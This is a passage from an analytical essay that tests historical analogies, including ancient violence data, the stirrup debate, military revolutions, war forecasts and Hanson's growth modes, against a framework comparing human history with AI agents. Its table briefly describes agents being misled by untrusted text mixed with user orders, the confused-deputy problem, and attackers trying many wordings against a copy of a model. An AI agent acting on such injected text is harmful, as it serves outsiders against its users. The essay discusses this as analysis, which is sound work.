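The largest study of what happened next in the Middle East is *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, by Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023). They gathered records of 3,539 skeletons of people aged 15 or over from seven modern countries, and counted those with weapon wounds or skull injuries. To exclude accidents, they ignored skull injuries below the line where a hat brim would sit, because falls usually damage the lower part of the head. That left 323 injured people, or 9.1 per cent.

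Baten and colleagues then compared the periods statistically, allowing for region, battle sites, royal tombs and whether a site was urban. For each period the calculation gives a coefficient *b*, in logarithms, relative to the Chalcolithic or Copper Age. The level of violence as a multiple of the Chalcolithic level is therefore roughly e^b. For the Middle Bronze Age, *b* is −1.815, and e^−1.815 is about 0.16. (The conversion is approximate because they added a small constant to each site's share of injured people before taking logarithms.)

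| Period | Years BCE | Skeletons | Violence, Chalcolithic = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neolithic, with some earlier remains | 12,000–4,500 | 1,186 | 0.26 |
| Chalcolithic | 4,500–3,300 | 581 | 1 |
| Early Bronze Age | 3,300–2,000 | 1,175 | 0.45 |
| Middle Bronze Age | 2,000–1,550 | 199 | 0.16 |
| Late Bronze Age | 1,550–1,200 | 65 | 2.0, but possibly chance |
| Iron Age | 1,200–400 | 333 | 0.33 |

Violence was low in the millennia when people in the region took up farming and peaked when the first cities and proto-states appeared. It then fell in the same centuries that states grew stronger. Baten and colleagues suggest that written law, courts and trade gave people other ways to settle quarrels. However, they did not measure the strength of law at each site, and they say they cannot draw causal conclusions.

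The later rise, which they attribute to drought, collapse and the expansion of empires, is less certain than the Chalcolithic peak. The Iron Age estimate is lower than the Early Bronze Age estimate and well inside the margin of error for the Middle Bronze Age, which runs from 0.04 to 0.66. Two thirds of all the skeletons also come from Turkey.

Weapons explain little of the pattern. Neither iron nor horses had a statistically significant effect, though with only 82 groups of skeletons the test could have missed a modest one. Bronze weapons became much more common in graves after about 3000 BCE, as injuries became rarer. Baten and colleagues think professional soldiers were taking over the fighting and states were directing it at external enemies.

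Levels of violence also varied widely among people with the same technology. Among Neolithic farmers in Europe, the share of people with skull injuries ranged from 7.4 per cent in France to 16.9 per cent in Denmark, according to figures compiled in *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (Fibiger, Ahlström and Smith, 2023). *Leveraging Multi‐Isotope Systems to Investigate Conflict, Food Insecurity, and Elevated Nitrogen Isotope* reports that the average number of skull injuries per person in the Nazca highlands of Peru rose from 0.10 to 0.80 between two successive periods, the second of which began around the year 1000, long after people there had started farming.

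Strong states don't always bring peace, either. In *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years*, McCool, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained a statistical model on nearly 8,000 skeletons from the Central Andes. On the coast, the estimated chance that a skeleton had no violent injury was about 0.83 at low population densities and 0.70 at high ones, but it was 0.82 whether or not people lived under a state. McCool and colleagues call the result about states tentative because their measure of political organisation was coarse. A stable climate mattered more than a good one. The model is modestly accurate. Given one injured and one uninjured skeleton, it would pick out the injured one about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing.

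Even population density did not have the same effect everywhere. Glowacki cites a study of 382 skeletons from the Nile Valley in which the earlier, sparser populations had more violent injuries than the later, denser ones.

These studies all measure the amount of violence, but Zhang and colleagues' claim is about the kind of violence. The human record gives that claim some support. Ancient rulers had servants killed to accompany them into the tomb, and Assyrian kings deported whole populations, which required an army and officials to organise the march. No band of foragers could have done either. But other cruelties that people associate with organised warfare are much older. Small societies mostly fought by raiding one another's camps, with little distinction between fighters and everyone else, and *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*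 finds that more complex societies were not clearly worse in that respect. So the rise of states brought new kinds of danger, while the total amount of violence rose in some periods and fell in others.

### Do machines make history?

Technological determinism is the view that a technology's properties determine the social changes that follow. Karl Marx wrote its best-known slogan, that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) examined how much of this view was true by dividing it into a claim about the order of inventions and a claim about their effects on society.

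Heilbroner largely agreed with Marx about the order of inventions. Inventors often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, and big leaps are rare. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example. His two main reasons were that people cannot build what they don't yet understand or what their workshops can't make. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-driven device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with some precision. James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries must also be able to supply the parts.

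Heilbroner's argument for a fixed pathway is better than anything in the HAE framework's references to history, though he offered it as a plausible hypothesis, not proof. It applies to those who develop a technology but not to those who adopt it later, since a village can get mobile phones without ever having had a landline.

Heilbroner was more cautious about whether technology determines the form of society. A steam-driven factory needs workers who arrive when the machines start, and managers to coordinate them. It does not need a capitalist, since the Soviet Union ran similar factories without any. Heilbroner remarked that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "capitalist". Society also affects which machines succeed. Interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England, for lack of government interest or a market, but succeeded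 in the United States, where the government supported them and labour was expensive. Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", a phrase from William James, and described technology as a mediating factor that shapes society and is shaped by it.

Heilbroner expressly left the technology of war out of his essay. This is a large omission for questions of security, because the effect of a weapon depends on how the other side responds, whereas a mill owner who installs a steam engine has no opponent trying to make it useless.

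### The stirrup and the knight

The most famous attempt to derive a social order from a military device concerns the stirrup. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White argued roughly as follows:

1. The stirrup reached the Franks, who ruled most of what is now France and western Germany, in the early eighth century.
2. Stirrups held a rider so firmly that he could clamp a lance under his arm and charge. The weight of the horse, and no longer the strength of his arm, drove the point home. Historians call this mounted shock combat.
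3. Charles Martel, the Franks' ruler in all but name, saw the advantage and wanted many more such horsemen.
4. Horses, armour and years of training were expensive, so he seized land from the Church and granted it to followers who promised to fight on horseback.
5. These followers became a warrior aristocracy that held land in return for service, which is the core of feudalism.

White credited the stirrup with Martel's turn to cavalry partly because he rejected another explanation. The German legal historian Heinrich Brunner had argued that Martel was responding to his war with the Muslim army he met near Poitiers in 732. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2016), White doubted that this threat was grave enough to justify reorganising a whole society and risking the Church's support. Such an argument by elimination fails if it leaves out a possible cause.

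Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked the book in a 1963 review called "Technical Determinism". They objected that White had built a long chain of deductions on very little evidence, and that even if stirrups made a new way of fighting possible, stirrups alone could not explain why anyone adopted it. KPU Pressbooks' *The Great Stirrup Controversy* describes the review as the first of several strongly critical replies.

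Later work weakened the second step most. In 1970 Bernard Bachrach pointed out that archaeologists had found few stirrups in Frankish graves of the period and that Martel's campaigns were largely sieges, in which cavalry is of limited use. The Bayeux Tapestry, made more than three hundred years after Martel, still shows many Norman horsemen throwing their spears or stabbing overarm. The charge with a lance under the arm probably became standard only around 1100. Alexander the Great's cavalry had charged with lances long before stirrups. *Medieval Feudalism and the Metal Stirrup* cites Frankish spears with a cross-piece, which kept the point from sinking too deep, as a sign that the Franks had understood the new technique, but foot soldiers and boar hunters also had uses for this kind of spear.

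Stronger evidence comes from other peoples who had stirrups but did not develop Frankish feudalism. Riders in China were using paired stirrups by the fourth century, and a Byzantine military manual from about 600 prescribes them for cavalry. The Avars, nomads who settled on the Hungarian plain, also had them. If the stirrup was the same everywhere, it cannot explain why these peoples' institutions differed from those of the Franks.

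How rulers could pay for horsemen explains more. Frankish kings collected little tax but could hand out land, their own or the Church's. Byzantine emperors still taxed in coin, so they could pay wages and keep command with officials they could dismiss. On the steppe, most men grew up riding and already owned horses, so nobody had to set aside estates to support them. These riders fought mainly with the bow. Anglo-Saxon landowners owed their king soldiers according to how much land they held. Those soldiers often rode to battle but fought on foot, as they did at Hastings in 1066.

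White knew about the Anglo-Saxons. He wrote that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to go through it, which is close to what his critics said against him. Yet he ended the chapter by declaring that few inventions had been as catalytic as the stirrup, a passage Sloan calls unequivocal. Only the cautious version of his argument has survived. Stirrups made riders steadier and cavalry more useful, and in a kingdom with much land and little cash, expensive cavalry helped a landed warrior class to grow.

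In a 1973 address, White said that historians cannot answer specific questions about the effects of present-day technology, though their knowledge may suggest questions that analysts tend to overlook. Someone who studies the stirrup, for example, learns to ask how a society will pay for a new weapon and who will control it.

### A military revolution without a fixed date

Michael Roberts, a British historian of Sweden, argued in a 1955 lecture in Belfast that a "military revolution" took place between 1560 and 1660. In his account it began with tactics, though guns might seem a stronger case than stirrups for technology determining what happened. Dutch and Swedish commanders arranged musketeers in thin lines, so that the front rank could fire and then make way for the next while it reloaded. This required constant drill, which in turn required permanent armies. To pay for these armies as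 they grew, governments raised taxes and hired officials, and the modern state took shape.

Geoffrey Parker studied the Spanish army in the Netherlands and found that it had many of the supposed innovations earlier. He moved the start of the military revolution to about 1500 and argued that fortresses were central to it. Cannon could knock down high medieval walls, so Italian engineers built low, thick ones with projecting bastions, from which defenders could fire along every face. An attacker now had to surround a town and starve it, which took far more men. Parker extended the period to 1800 and used these changes to help explain European conquests overseas.

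Jeremy Black, a specialist in the eighteenth century, thought that the more important changes came after 1660. By around 1700, musketeers could defend themselves at close quarters with bayonets, so armies no longer needed pikemen. Armies also grew fastest after governments had gained firmer control at home. If so, strong states produced large armies, and Roberts and Parker had much of the causation backwards. John Lynn also disputed Parker's account, arguing that French forces besieging towns were not much larger in 1700 than they had been before the new fortresses were built.

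Clifford Rogers, a historian of the Hundred Years War, found major changes before any of these. In the fourteenth century, foot soldiers with pikes and longbows began to defeat mounted knights, as Flemish townsmen did at Courtrai in 1302. In the fifteenth, better guns made castles vulnerable. Rogers proposed that change came in short bursts separated by longer periods of slower change, and he counted Parker's fortresses and the later growth of armies among the bursts.

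Each historian found the decisive period in or near the one he knew best. That doesn't make them all wrong, since armies in 1700 differed enormously from armies in 1300. Rogers's version fits the evidence best because it doesn't require one cause to explain four centuries of change. But it gives little support to the idea that a single invention changed Europe's security, and because it already includes several bursts of change, it can easily accommodate a newly discovered burst.

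The main danger to civilians sometimes came from how armies were funded rather than from their guns. In the late sixteenth century, Spain could recruit soldiers for the Netherlands much faster than it could pay them, and they mutinied dozens of times. In November 1576, unpaid troops sacked Antwerp, one of the richest cities in Europe, and killed thousands of people. Like the craftsmen who left their kin in Childe's account, the townspeople were endangered by an unfinished institution, in this case an army larger than the treasury could support.

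### Three forecasts of future war

People who try to foresee a weapon's effects cannot choose their evidence with hindsight, as historians can. Three well-known forecasts show what forecasters tend to miss.

Jan Bloch, a banker and railway owner from Warsaw, published a six-volume study of future war in 1898. New rifles fired faster and further than older ones and gave off little smoke to reveal the shooter. He predicted that men in trenches would use them to stop almost any attack across open ground, and that the spade would matter as much as the rifle. He expected armies of millions to face each other, with neither side able to win, until hunger, debt and revolution ended the war. Bloch concluded that war between great powers had become impossible, except as suicide.

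Bloch's account of the battlefield was accurate. The Western Front barely moved between late 1914 and early 1918, and the war brought down the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies. But his conclusion was wrong, because governments went to war anyway. Many officers had learned from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 that attacks could still succeed, since Japanese infantry had taken entrenched positions, though with terrible casualties. Bloch also underestimated institutions. Governments kept their economies going for four years by borrowing from their citizens, rationing food and bringing women into the arms factories. Armies eventually changed their doctrine too, the methods they train soldiers to use. By 1918 attackers combined short, accurate bombardments with small groups of infantry, and later with tanks and aircraft, and the front began to move again.

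In November 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". He said the sky was too large to guard, so the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed one's own. The Italian general Giulio Douhet had argued since 1921 that bombing cities would quickly break a nation's will. In 1937 British planners extrapolated from a small number of First World War raids and estimated that a German air offensive could kill 600,000 people in sixty days.

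German air raids, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 British civilians in the Second World War. Baldwin was right that some bombers would reach their targets, and the people of Hamburg and Tokyo suffered much of what he had feared. But an air force has to keep flying raids, and it can be worn down even if 95 per cent of its bombers get through each time. If it loses a share *p* of its aircraft on each raid, a crew's chance of surviving *n* raids is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With losses of 5 per cent, a crew has about a 21 per cent chance of surviving thirty raids (0.95^30).

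Baldwin left out a defence that did not yet exist. British engineers first demonstrated the principle of radar in 1935, and by 1940 the Royal Air Force had connected radar stations and human observers to control rooms that directed fighters by radio. Radar needed this organisation because its readings were of little use if they reached pilots too late. Civilian morale also held up much better than Douhet had expected, in Germany as well as in Britain. Nuclear weapons later made Baldwin's sentence truer than it had been in 1932, because a defence that stops ninety-five aircraft in a hundred still fails if any one of the other five can destroy a city.

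From the early 1990s, writers predicted different kinds of cyberwar. In *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt predicted that the side that knew more about the battlefield and could organise its forces as a network would win. The use of drones and cheap sensors has since confirmed much of that prediction. Other writers predicted an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise computer attack that would be enough to cripple a country. Thomas Rid replied in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that no computer attack so far had been an act of war in the full sense, meaning one that was violent, political and intended to coerce an opponent. He classed the known attacks as sabotage, espionage and subversion.

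The forecasters were right that states would attack physical equipment through software. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and in December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. But power returned within hours because Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand. When Russia invaded in February 2022, its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems. The Ukrainian government kept working, partly because it had begun moving its data to servers abroad, and Russia later did most of its damage to the power grid with missiles and drones.

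The "electronic Pearl Harbor" forecasts left out repair and paid too little attention to crime. For most organisations, the usual attacker has been a gang that locks their files and demands a ransom. This business grew once cryptocurrencies made large anonymous payments easy. In 2021 one such gang caused the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast to shut down for several days. Rid's scepticism has held up better than the predictions of a knockout blow, but it rests partly on how hard destructive attacks are to carry out. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant and a great deal of skilled work. If that work became easy, destructive attacks could become much more common, and the outcome would depend on whether repair became easier as well.

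## How well do historical analogies predict?

Forecasts tend to become famous by being strikingly right or wrong, so three famous forecasts of war cannot show how often people who reason from the past go wrong. Philosophers have asked what an analogy needs to support a prediction, and psychologists and historians have checked how such predictions turn out.

### When an analogy supports a prediction

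In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants, since they orbit the sun like the Earth, and several turn on an axis and have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out his argument in a type of table that the philosopher Mary Hesse introduced in 1966, with the Earth (the source) in one column and Mars (the target) in the other.

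The accepted similarities, such as that both planets orbit the Sun, form the *positive analogy*. The known differences, such as that Mars has hardly any air, form the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of facts about the Earth that may or may not hold on Mars, such as the presence of life. (John Maynard Keynes had discussed analogies in these terms in 1921.) To argue from analogy is to infer that something in the neutral analogy also holds in the target.

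Counting similarities and subtracting differences is not a reliable way to judge an argument from analogy, because many similarities are irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. If one swan matches a second in colour and the second matches a third, the first matches the third, and the same is true of lines and length. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude from this similarity that lines of the same length do too.

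Hesse therefore looked at how the facts within each column are connected. In her view, an analogy supports a prediction only if the shared features are causally related to the predicted one in the source and the target lacks nothing essential to that link. Reid's argument is weak by this standard because he did not show that an orbit or a moon helps to produce life.

Her causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He knew that pointed metal attracted electricity, but not how this was related to the twelve properties. He correctly guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and asked for an experiment to test this.

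In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds among different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. An atom can remind a student of the solar system even though an electron looks nothing like a planet. According to her structure-mapping theory, the best analogies match whole networks of relations, especially relations that link other relations, such as one fact causing another.

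A close match in structure can still mislead. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that Mars might also support life. The lakes resemble today's frozen Mars more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but cold makes life harder, so Mars is more likely to have supported life then than now.

In 2010 the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a test that avoids this mistake. The person offering an analogy must first explain how the shared features are connected to the predicted one in the source case. The connection may be a cause, a strong statistical pattern or, in mathematics, a proof, but for a prediction from history it will nearly always be causal. Critics then check whether the target case lacks anything the connection depends on.

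Even a sound analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation. Charles Darwin thought that the breeding of domestic animals made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He based the rest of his case on the many facts the theory could explain.

### The three revolutions, row by row

The three-revolutions analogy is based on the similarity that humans and agents both gained the ability to reason, use tools and work in groups. The prediction is that each new ability brings its own kind of security problem.

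The same relation, a new ability bringing a new danger, appears three times in each column of the analogy, but such patterns are easy to find. A bakery's growth also fits the pattern, though nobody would use it to forecast attacks on AI agents. The bakery begins as a plan, which can fail through bad arithmetic, then acquires ovens, which can burn people, and then joins a delivery network, where a supplier can go bankrupt.

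Bartha's test asks for a mechanism in the human case. Zhang and colleagues name none, so the table uses the most plausible candidates.

| Revolution and HAE level | What could have endangered people | Do agents share the mechanism? | Differences that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (Thinker) | Language let people mislead one another about things they had not seen | Largely: an agent also acts on statements it cannot check | A listener usually knows who is speaking, but a model receives its user's orders and a stranger's text together. Many agents share one model, so a wording that fools one may fool them all |
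| Tool (Doer) | Weapons let one person injure others more severely or from further away | Partly: tools increase the harm an agent can do, but the bad intention often belongs to an outsider who has tricked it | Developers choose an agent's permissions and can withdraw them from every copy at once. Nobody could recall the spear |
| Social (Society) | People came to depend on strangers and rulers before they had protection against them, and crowded settlements spread disease | Partly: agents rely on one another's messages and can pass on harmful text, but they have no kin to leave | People vary in their resistance to a disease or a lie, while copies of one model share its weaknesses. Developers can rewrite the rules for messages within months |

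The cognitive analogy matches AI agents most closely in mechanism, but it has the least historical evidence because remains such as bones and beads do not show whether people lied. The social analogy has better evidence, such as the sack of Antwerp by an army its rulers could not pay, but the causes match only loosely.

The tool row has a different problem. One of the Doer's main threats is the confused deputy, whose closest human equivalent is an official or servant tricked into misusing a superior's authority. That danger comes from delegation, which is part of social life. The human case therefore belongs under the social revolution, but the HAE framework puts the threat under the tool revolution.

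Differences in speed and adaptation affect every row. People took centuries to develop courts and police, but developers and attackers can both change their methods within months. An attacker with access to the same model can also try thousands of wordings in private and use only the one that works, whereas a raider could not practise on a copy of the village he meant to attack. History is therefore a poor guide to how long a new danger to agents will last, even where we can use it to identify the danger correctly.

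The philosopher John Norton argues that an inference by analogy is justified by particular facts about the two cases, not by a general rule of analogy. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon and could infer mountains because sunlight strikes high ground first there, as it does on Earth. For AI agents, the corresponding fact might be that any new way to act gives others a new opportunity for abuse. Engineers can check this by examining the agents themselves.

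### How often analogies give the right answer

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether analogies help experts predict how real conflicts end. They wrote short descriptions of eight conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover in telecommunications and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised those that had already happened, and discarded the answers of anyone who recognised one. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes, so random guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time on average.

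Some of the experts simply chose an outcome from a list. Others had to describe as many similar cases as they could, list the similarities and differences, rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and pick the listed outcome closest to how it had ended. Under a fixed rule, the outcome matched to the highest-rated case became the forecast.

| Source of the forecast | Forecasts | Correct, average over the conflicts |
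|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 28% |
| Experts without analogies | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all | 97 | 46% |
| Experts who gave only one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts who gave two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies did better than unaided judgment in seven of the eight conflicts. A difference as large as the one between 32 and 46 per cent would arise by chance about one time in twenty-five. Their accuracy varied a lot, however. They were right 92 per cent of the time for the dam but only 8 per cent for the takeover, where guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

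*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports that experts relying on their own judgment predicted the outcomes of conflicts little better than novices did. In the experiment on analogies, people with at least five years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than those with less experience. Discussing the problem with colleagues did not help either.

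The fixed rule was useful because experts sometimes ignored their own evidence. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the analogies they had just supplied. The experts were right in 25 per cent of these cases, and the rule would have been right in 45 per cent. But a simple vote among all the analogies the experts had collected was only 40 per cent correct, which was worse than using each expert's closest case.

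Green and Armstrong partly acknowledge the experiment's limits. They tested only eight conflicts and did not assign experts to the methods at random. People who can recall several similar disputes may also know more about such disputes. If so, some of the gain from having two or more analogies came from that knowledge rather than from the method.

Even the best group was wrong 40 per cent of the time, on questions that suited it well. Strikes and takeovers are common, some of the experts had lived through similar ones, and all of them could choose from a short list of outcomes. The three-revolutions analogy has only one source case, which no one alive has experienced directly, and nobody has listed the possible outcomes.

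### Munich, Korea and Vietnam

People can also choose an analogy for reasons that have nothing to do with its merits. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked political science students at Stanford to advise on an imaginary crisis in which a large, aggressive country threatened a small democracy. He gave everyone the same strategic facts but varied some irrelevant details.

In one version of the crisis, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. Students whose version recalled the 1930s, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler at Munich, recommended more forceful intervention. But they rated the crisis as no more similar to the Second World War than the other students did, which suggests that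 the details influenced them without their noticing.

The experiment shows that such cues can change the advice people give, but its participants were students discussing an invented crisis, so it cannot show how strongly the cues affect officials. Comparing AI agents to human civilisation could have a similar effect. A reader who learns that a group of agents is called a "Society" may expect it to have classes, laws or revolts before seeing any evidence that it does.

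In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how President Lyndon Johnson's advisers used history in 1965, when they decided to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of ground troops to the South. Khong studied records of private meetings as well as public speeches, and concluded that analogies had helped the advisers judge what was at stake, which options would work and what could go wrong. Some scholars, by contrast, think politicians mention history only to justify what they have already decided.

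In his view, the Korean War mattered most. It suggested that American troops could save a non-communist South from a communist North, but also that going too far could bring China into the war, as it had in 1950. These lessons help explain why Johnson rejected both withdrawal and the much heavier bombing that some of his generals wanted.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected by listing differences between the two wars. In Korea, the United States had a mandate from the United Nations, substantial help from allies and a South Korean government that could hold its country together. The enemy had openly invaded across the border. In South Vietnam, governments kept falling and many of the guerrillas were southerners. Ball preferred the comparison with France, which had lost its war in Vietnam after the siege of Dien Bien Phu in 1954. His colleagues replied that America was much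 stronger than France and was not fighting for a colony.

Ball's forecast was better, but one success does not show that his method is reliable. Khong attributes the others' mistake to a general tendency to pick a case that comes easily to mind and looks similar on the surface, and then to interpret new information to fit it. Rusk was responsible for East Asia at the State Department when the Korean War began. Direct experience made analogies more accurate in Green and Armstrong's experiment, but Rusk's experience may have made the wrong case more vivid to him.

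### Old technology forecasts, marked

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel had judged fewer than half of these forecasts correct and on time, although the share for computing and communications was about 80 per cent.

Shannon Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods in 2013. Forecasts that used numerical methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than those that did not, and near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when.

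In a 2018 paper, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory assessed 1990s forecasts of military technology around 2020. They judged the forecasts quite accurate overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other technology with physical effects.

These results are encouraging for predicting which abilities agents will have, but they do not measure how well people predict what others will do once a new ability exists. A forecaster in 1995 could have correctly predicted that soldiers would have small airborne cameras by 2020 without any idea of how their enemies would hide from them. The results also do not show how well analogy works on its own, since many of the forecasters relied on trends or on knowledge of current research.

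*The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965), edited by the historian Bruce Mazlish, tried to use history more directly. It came out of a NASA-supported project, and its contributors asked what America's railways could teach about the effects of space travel. Alfred Chandler and Stephen Salsbury wrote about how railways had changed business management, and Leo Marx about their place in the American imagination. The economist Robert Fogel had recently estimated that the American economy of 1890 would have been only a few per cent smaller without railways, which was a reason to doubt grand claims about any single technology.

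The book, which is mostly about railways, is more useful as a set of questions than as a forecast. Trains had paying customers almost from the start, but rockets long depended mainly on governments, and nobody has walked on the moon since 1972. The largest everyday benefits of spaceflight have come from satellites that carry calls, observe the weather and help people navigate. For these, the telegraph would have been a better comparison than the railway. Historians who draw an analogy from only one source can miss a better comparison, however carefully they study that source.

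### A worked example: Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson derived an unusually precise forecast from human history. He divided the history of the world economy into three "growth modes" (hunting, farming and industry). Output doubles at a regular interval within each mode, and each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, in which output would double in days.

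An earlier draft by Hanson, from May 2000, gives the doubling times. Dividing each by the next gives the speed-ups.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 224,000 ÷ 909 ≈ 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 909 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 144 |
| Next mode, if the speed-up is 144 | 6.3 years ÷ 144 ≈ 16 days | 144 |
| Next mode, if the speed-up is 246 | 6.3 years ÷ 246 ≈ 9 days | 246 |

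The result looks precise because the two speed-ups happen to be similar. To see how little two cases can establish, suppose that the natural logarithms of all speed-ups come from one normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). Statisticians then calculate a range that should contain the next value 95 per cent of the time:

x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

Here x̄ is the average of the logarithms (5.24), s their standard deviation (0.38) and n the number of cases (2). The multiplier t is larger for small samples, because they give poor estimates of the true spread, and with two cases it is 12.7. The predicted range for the next speed-up is therefore about 0.5 to 68,000. At the fast end, output might double every 49 minutes. At the slow end, it might double every 12 years, slower than industrial growth.

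Hanson also gives a third transition, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, so growth sped up by a factor of about 152. Including this transition narrows the range to between 3 days and 8 weeks. But Hanson says that brain growth is not obviously growth in economic output, and nearly all the apparent precision depends on including this transition.

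The industrial doubling time is also uncertain. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years, but Hanson's model gives 6.3 years because it treats the change from farming to industry as still going on. *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* estimates that industry grew about 60 times faster than farming based on the observed figure, or about 150 times faster based on the model's. Using the observed figure throughout gives a next doubling time of roughly 22 to 90 days.

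A four-mode model, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fits the same data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. It splits the move to industry into two smaller steps, with speed-ups of about 15 and 4, so the next doubling time could be anything from about three weeks to four years. Hanson preferred the three-mode model partly because he found it hard to say what the mode with a 58-year doubling time was. His preference is reasonable, but a forecast of days instead of years depends on choosing the three-mode model.

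The model does worse on timing. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when Hanson wrote.

### Unreliable data and the case for using it anyway

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) criticised a related forecast, which assumes that growth accelerates continuously. The economist Michael Kremer had argued in 1993 that for most of history, the growth rate rose in proportion to the human population, because more people have more ideas. If so, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 100 years, the next take 50, 25 and so on, so the formula reaches infinity after 200 years.

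In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But by 2020 it was growing by only about 1 per cent a year. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a more careful version of this kind of model, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He found that growth had accelerated more gently than in Kremer's model, but that output would still become infinite, most likely around 2047. He did not take this literally, since infinite output would break the laws of physics.

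Garfinkel objected mainly to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The better archaeological evidence did not clearly show continuous acceleration. Growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that could have been a one-off change.

Garfinkel called Hanson's three modes the neatest alternative to continuous acceleration and did not aim his objection at them. But the objection affects Hanson too, because he used many of the same population estimates. For almost all of the foraging era, Hanson had only two figures: about ten thousand people two million years ago, and half a million at some time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Garfinkel thought growth in earlier eras was more likely to have been irregular, with some rough upper limit, than to have followed a smooth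 curve. If it was irregular, Hanson's modes have no exact doubling times to divide.

Roodman raised a more theoretical objection in the discussion of Garfinkel's paper. Taken literally, Hanson's equations imply that every later economic revolution was already under way two million years ago, on a scale too small to notice. They do not explain how one state of the economy produces the next. In Bartha's terms, the analogy lacks a connection within its source. Hanson does suggest one, that a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density. This is plausible, but it does not determine how much faster the new mode must be.

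These forecasts are most defensible without their precise numbers. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano argued that history supports only a "maybe, maybe not" about rapid acceleration, but that even this is an important correction for people who assume the future will resemble the recent past. Roodman adds that standard economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than it explains two centuries of steady growth. Garfinkel accepts that if growth has already jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50 per cent, though the exact figure depends on what one assumed beforehand.

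This defence convincingly supports the modest claim that growth could accelerate again, but it does not justify a doubling time of 9 to 16 days. Neither claim identifies the dangers that faster growth would bring.

### How to make such forecasts better

Using several cases helps most when the forecaster did not choose them to support a conclusion. Green and Armstrong retell a story about Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a new school curriculum in Israel. His colleagues expected the project to take 18 to 30 months, but it took eight years. After they made that estimate, Kahneman asked the most experienced colleague how similar projects had gone. The colleague recalled that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years.

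Predicting from a single case is risky, even if it is the closest one available. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, they relied on the safety record of Milford Haven, a port in Wales, because it was the most comparable site. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

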